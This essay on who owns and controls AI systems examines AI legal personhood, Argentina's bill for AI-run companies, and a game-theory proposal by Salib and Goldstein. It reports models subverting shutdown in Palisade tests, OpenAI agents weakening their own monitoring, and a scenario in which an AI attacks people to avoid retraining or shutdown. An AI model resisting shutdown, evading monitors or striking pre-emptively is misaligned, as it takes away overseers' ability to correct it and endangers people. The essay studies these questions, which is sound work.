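People who say "my AI" could mean any of four things, and the law gives them different rights in each.

| | Who usually has it | What that person can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: the weights, and any legal rights in them | The developer | Change it, license it or withdraw it | Copyright in the weights is uncertain |
| A copy: a file of weights on a particular machine | Whoever downloaded it | Run it, and often modify it | The licence may restrict its use |
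| An account: permission to use a model on someone else's machines | The customer | Send requests and receive answers | The company can change or end the service |
| The output: a text, picture or program | The customer, under most companies' terms | Use it, sell it or keep it secret | There may be no copyright to stop others from copying it |

An algorithm sets a model's weights during training, so it is doubtful that they have the human author that copyright generally requires. Developers therefore rely heavily on secrecy and contracts to protect the weights, but secrecy no longer works once they publish them.

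An account with an AI company gives a customer contractual permission to use a model, not a share in it. *The Law of Stop* describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access until 1 July. Customers lost access but no property. The withdrawal would not have affected someone running a downloaded model at home.

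Companies' terms often seem to give users broad rights in a model's output, but a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign to the user all of the company's rights in the output, "if any". The user can still sell a report that a model wrote, but may be unable to stop a rival from reprinting it.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out letting the AI itself own things and answer for them, which would be one way to fill these gaps. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies, including courts, from recognising AI as a legal person.

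None of these states first investigated whether AI systems have minds. Utah's list also includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, and Idaho's covers animals and features of the environment. The lists are partly a response to campaigns for legal rights for rivers and lakes. They do not include companies, although companies, like lakes, have no feelings.

A ban on legal personhood for AI doesn't make AI the property of its users. The Moon, for example, is not a legal person, and nobody owns it. The bans keep liability with people and companies. If an AI could be sued in its own name, its developer could use that to avoid paying damages, especially if the AI had no money.

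Courts have long allowed lawsuits against objects without supposing that the objects had minds. In admiralty law, someone injured by a ship can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. This is convenient when the owner is abroad or hard to identify. A legislature could likewise let people sue an AI system backed by an insurance fund while still regarding the system as only a tool. It could also deny personhood to a system that had aims of its own. An AI system's legal status is therefore poor evidence of whether it is only a tool, though it is a good indication of whom lawmakers and judges want to pay for the harm it causes.

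## Proposals for who should own and control systems that reason

Legislators can decide the legal status of future AI systems without settling what those systems are. By late 2026 they had four proposals to choose from. The head of Microsoft's AI division wanted AI to stay wholly subordinate to people. Anthropic owned its AI system and was training it to use judgment, including about when to refuse. Two academics wanted capable AI systems to be able to hold property and make contracts. Argentina's government proposed a new type of company for AI to run.

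### Complete subordination

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in a September 2026 article in Mint that AI should remain subordinate to humans. He describes AI agents as "internally hollow" programs that pursue goals humans give them, and he thinks humanity's future depends on keeping them that way. He sees no evidence that AI is conscious and thinks consciousness may occur only in living things. He also worries about control, and asks readers to imagine that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had believed their makers were unfairly imprisoning them.

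The argument about control doesn't depend on the one about consciousness, since a system that feels nothing could still act as if it were trying to escape. Suleyman himself makes this point in Mint's *Humanity's choices on AI today will shape the future*. He cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even after explicit instructions not to. These results are a good reason to worry about control but a weaker reason to blame talk of AI rights, because a model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid interruptions without any idea that it has rights.

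Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct along these lines for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that rule, the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring should have stopped and reported that they couldn't finish. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows how well models would follow it.

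Other writers reject AI rights on broader grounds. In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue against personhood, citing doubts about consciousness, the architecture of AI systems and the danger of losing control. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, hold that machines aren't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. The essay *Tool or Colleague?* observes that the case for AI personhood follows the same path as earlier cases for companies, animals and trees.

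Companies can own property because that is useful to people. They are an exception to Suleyman's claim that empathy for other conscious beings drove earlier expansions of rights, though the claim is largely true of abolition and animal welfare. Somebody could likewise argue that letting AI own property would be useful to people, without claiming that AI has feelings.

"Human control" also does not specify which humans are in control. A perfectly subordinate bookkeeping system would help an embezzler as much as an honest accountant, just as the models in Köbis's experiments mostly cheated when told to. Microsoft can add rules against helping with crimes, but the model then needs some judgment to apply them and is no longer wholly subordinate to its user.

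In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) describes a moral difficulty with systems that might be moral persons or might fall far short, when nobody can tell which. If people give such a system full rights, they may sacrifice important human interests for something that has no interests. If they don't, they may be treating a person as an appliance.

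Suleyman, much like Bryson, proposes not building such systems. In a post covered by the Los Angeles Times in *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he called developing conscious AI "reckless" and said that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop. He also said new evidence would change his mind. But in September he had argued that a model's statements about its feelings, and even the preferences it reveals by its choices, show only what its training put there. If so, it is hard to see what evidence could persuade him, short of a settled theory of consciousness, which scientists don't have.

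### Anthropic's property, with permission to refuse

Suleyman mainly criticized Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's character. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and wrote it mainly for Claude to read. Claude remains the company's property, but Anthropic wants it to have good values, not just to obey.

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to act as a "conscientious objector", even towards Anthropic. Claude may decline a task and explain why, but it should not deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage work, or resist retraining or shutdown. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize supporting human oversight over its other values, because training is imperfect and people need to be able to correct any bad values that neither Claude nor Anthropic has noticed.

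Microsoft and Anthropic both want models that accept shutdown, so they are closer in practice than their public argument suggests. They differ more over what a model should think of itself. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman wants developers to build models that never suggest they have interests, whereas Anthropic says it isn't sure whether Claude's interests matter morally and thinks the question is serious enough to warrant caution.

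Suleyman calls this circular and compares it to a "hall of mirrors". Anthropic trains Claude on a text that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, Claude then writes movingly about its inner life, and people take this as a sign that it may have one.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's reports about consciousness have roots in its training data, which includes the constitution itself, and says it doesn't treat them as evidence that Claude is conscious. It also gives little weight to Claude's agreement with the document. Anthropic could train Claude to deny having any moral status, but it thinks the evidence doesn't justify such confidence. That denial would also be a product of training, so it would be no more independent than a trained expression of doubt.

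Suleyman's charge is more convincing as a description of the effect on the public. In February 2026 Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3, a model it was retiring. The model said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a blog. Readers of a first-person blog don't see a warning about training data beside every sentence.

Besides what Claude says, Anthropic points to signs of introspection and to internal states that mirror joy or satisfaction, according to the Los Angeles Times. These would be harder to produce with a single document. But a network that learns to predict human writing might need some internal representation of joy to predict what joyful people write.

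Anthropic's comparison of Claude to an employee raises a more awkward problem, and the company admits in its constitution that the comparison has limits. Claude isn't paid, can't resign and never agreed to the job the way a person would. These differences matter only if Claude has interests. If it does, Anthropic is selling the work of someone who can't leave, and letting Claude refuse particular tasks doesn't change that. Anthropic also earns money from Claude's work while deciding how cautious to be about its interests.

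Anthropic, a private company, chose the values behind Claude's refusals. It publishes those values, so people can at least object to them, but a customer who disagrees can do little except use another model.

### Contracts with a machine that has its own goals

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also propose rights for AI, but their aim is to protect people. They imagine an AI system of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with its owner's. It can anticipate what people will do, and it might win or lose a fight with them.

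Their model has two players, humanity and the AI, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything meant to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so it includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

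If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers, but they argue that property law helps create such incentives. An owner is entitled to all of an AI's time and earnings, so the AI has none of its own to spend on its goals, and anything it does for them is a loss to the owner. If an AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want the replacement, and the courts and police will back the company. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first. The company benefits from replacing it, while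 everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.

New punishments for AI wouldn't help, because they wouldn't deter a system that already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted would help a little. In one version of the model, people keep the AI working for them but treat it better, which moves 1,500 points from people to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

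This solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, people must give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which leaves them with less than 2,999. They would then do better by leaving the AI alone, and the AI would attack. This promise is also hard to believe, because people lose whatever the AI gains and so always have a motive to break the promise.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it could use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, each side would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing back. Each trade under an enforceable contract earns both sides 3 points, far less than the 5,000 that either could win by attacking, but they can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack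 ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

Trade doesn't make peace certain, because attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. Each side therefore needs some confidence in the other. If V is the total value of the expected trades and p is the probability that the other side will trade peacefully, trading is better when

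p × V > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

With 1,667 trades expected, each side would have to be 99.9% sure of the other. With 2,000, it would need to be just over 50% sure, and with 3,334, about 17%. So peace depends on the prospect of many future trades, and becomes much safer as their number grows.

Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that players value later trades less. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the players are patient. If each trade is worth 1% less to a player than the one before, all future trades together are worth at most 300 points, however many there are. For the total to exceed 5,000, the decline has to be less than 0.06% per trade. Very frequent trading would make the decline per trade smaller, but an AI that expected to lose its rights next year would have little reason to be patient.

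The model also assumes that the AI has stable aims. The evidence for this in current AI systems is weak, since their stated preferences vary with how the question is asked, and in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment those preferences didn't make them work harder. Salib and Goldstein are writing about future systems that make long-term plans, so this is mainly an objection to granting the rights now. But they think it is safer to grant the rights too early than too late, partly because granting them early would show that people intend to cooperate.

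It is also unclear who would hold the rights. Salib and Goldstein treat AI as one player and leave open how to count AI systems. If a model runs as thousands of copies, someone has to decide which copy owns the money and whether a retrained version is still liable for the old version's debts. A developer could also train an AI to pursue whatever benefits the developer, which would effectively give the company control of the AI's money.

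Promises to an AI are only as credible as the law behind them. Salib and Goldstein admit that no court could enforce an agreement not to attack, since the winner would control the courts. They rely on small contracts instead, and argue that people would keep honouring these because they profit from them. But Salib and Goldstein also expect people to unite against AI systems if some of them did something terrifying, and don't think the AI systems' rights would prevent this. A peaceful AI would then have to worry about how every other AI behaves.

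Their evidence that trade promotes peace is about people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. It also may not apply to AI systems, which might be able to copy themselves or rapidly increase their own intelligence, as people can't.

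Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to keep their activities private. They would also impose duties on these systems, such as disclosing how they use computing power, and fine those that broke the rules, since an AI that has money can lose it. But an AI could still use its earnings to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from people or to gain from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain such a system.

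The proposal makes most sense if people have already built an AI with conflicting goals and can't reliably control it. Building only systems that people can correct would be safer, if possible, but the proposal might still serve as a fallback.

### Argentina's companies without employees

A government might want AI to hold property in order to attract business. In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a draft law with a new corporate category for businesses that AI operates, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, then promoted the idea in the Financial Times. They described a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own and run, with or without human shareholders. They compared it to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which they credited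 with inventing limited liability.

Harari replied in the same newspaper. According to Daily Maverick's account of the exchange, he argued that legal personhood would give an AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, with no human left to hold accountable. The threat of prison can restrain a human executive but not a machine. He also noted that the Dutch East India Company had ruled Batavia, now Jakarta, for its own enrichment, and warned of an "AI-state" whose inhabitants might live under non-human corporations.

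Milei answered that legal personhood would make AI easier to govern because authorities could monitor an AI company, fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. He added that Harari had praised limited liability in his book *Sapiens*.

Much of this argument concerned a kind of company that the bill would not create. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the bill provides for an "automated company" with a human administrator, who may use AI to make decisions but must supervise the results. The company would be liable for damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, adds that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, cited supermarkets without cashiers as an existing example of automated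 companies.

So the bill is closer to the tool view than Milei's description of it is. The company would be the legal person, as companies already are, and people would still have to answer for it. Harari's objection applies better to the newspaper article than to the bill, although the human administrator could be a formality. One person might sign for hundreds of companies without understanding any of them. Unlimited liability would discourage that, but a promoter can't pay more than they own.

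The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley, writing in Daily Maverick, dislikes Milei's enthusiasm for deregulation but accepts the argument about accountability. If an unnamed agent drains someone's bank account, the victim has nobody to sue, whereas authorities can punish a legal person. Sidley concludes that personhood would be a "leash" on AI. But someone who builds an agent to steal money has no reason to register it. Registration would work better for honest businesses, and authorities can already hold those accountable through their owners. Dissolving a company also wouldn't delete its AI, which could keep working for another company.

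*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Google DeepMind's Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025), takes a more flexible approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, rather than looking for a property that makes something a person. A legislature could, for instance, let people sue an insured AI system, as they can sue a ship, without letting the system own land or hire people. This would provide most of the accountability Milei says he wants while withholding much of the power Harari fears.

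The bill was still in committee in late September 2026, when *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* ("Milei seeks to present Argentina as a 'testing ground'"), in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, reported on the opposition to it. Óscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, called legal personality for autonomous AI irresponsible and dangerous. The bill also covers decentralised organisations that run on a software protocol, which El País reports AI agents could create. These organisations may deserve more attention than the companies without employees, because it is less obvious who would be in charge of them.

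### Governing a society and driving a car

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

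Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will (Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The two sides may have been talking about different things. An employee's prediction that people will hand over decisions isn't company policy, and an executive can want a machine to make life-critical decisions in traffic or surgery without wanting it to run a country. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also compete, so each gains from appearing to be on humanity's side.

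Amodei's distinction is sound for a single self-driving car, even though braking is a life-critical decision. But a system that performs enough tasks can end up governing. If one system routes all the cars in a city, it also decides which streets get the noise, which neighbourhoods wait longest and how quickly an ambulance gets through. A city council normally makes those choices, and people can vote it out. The council could keep its authority by setting the system's priorities and changing them when residents complain, but it would need staff who still understood the traffic well enough to tell when the system was wrong.
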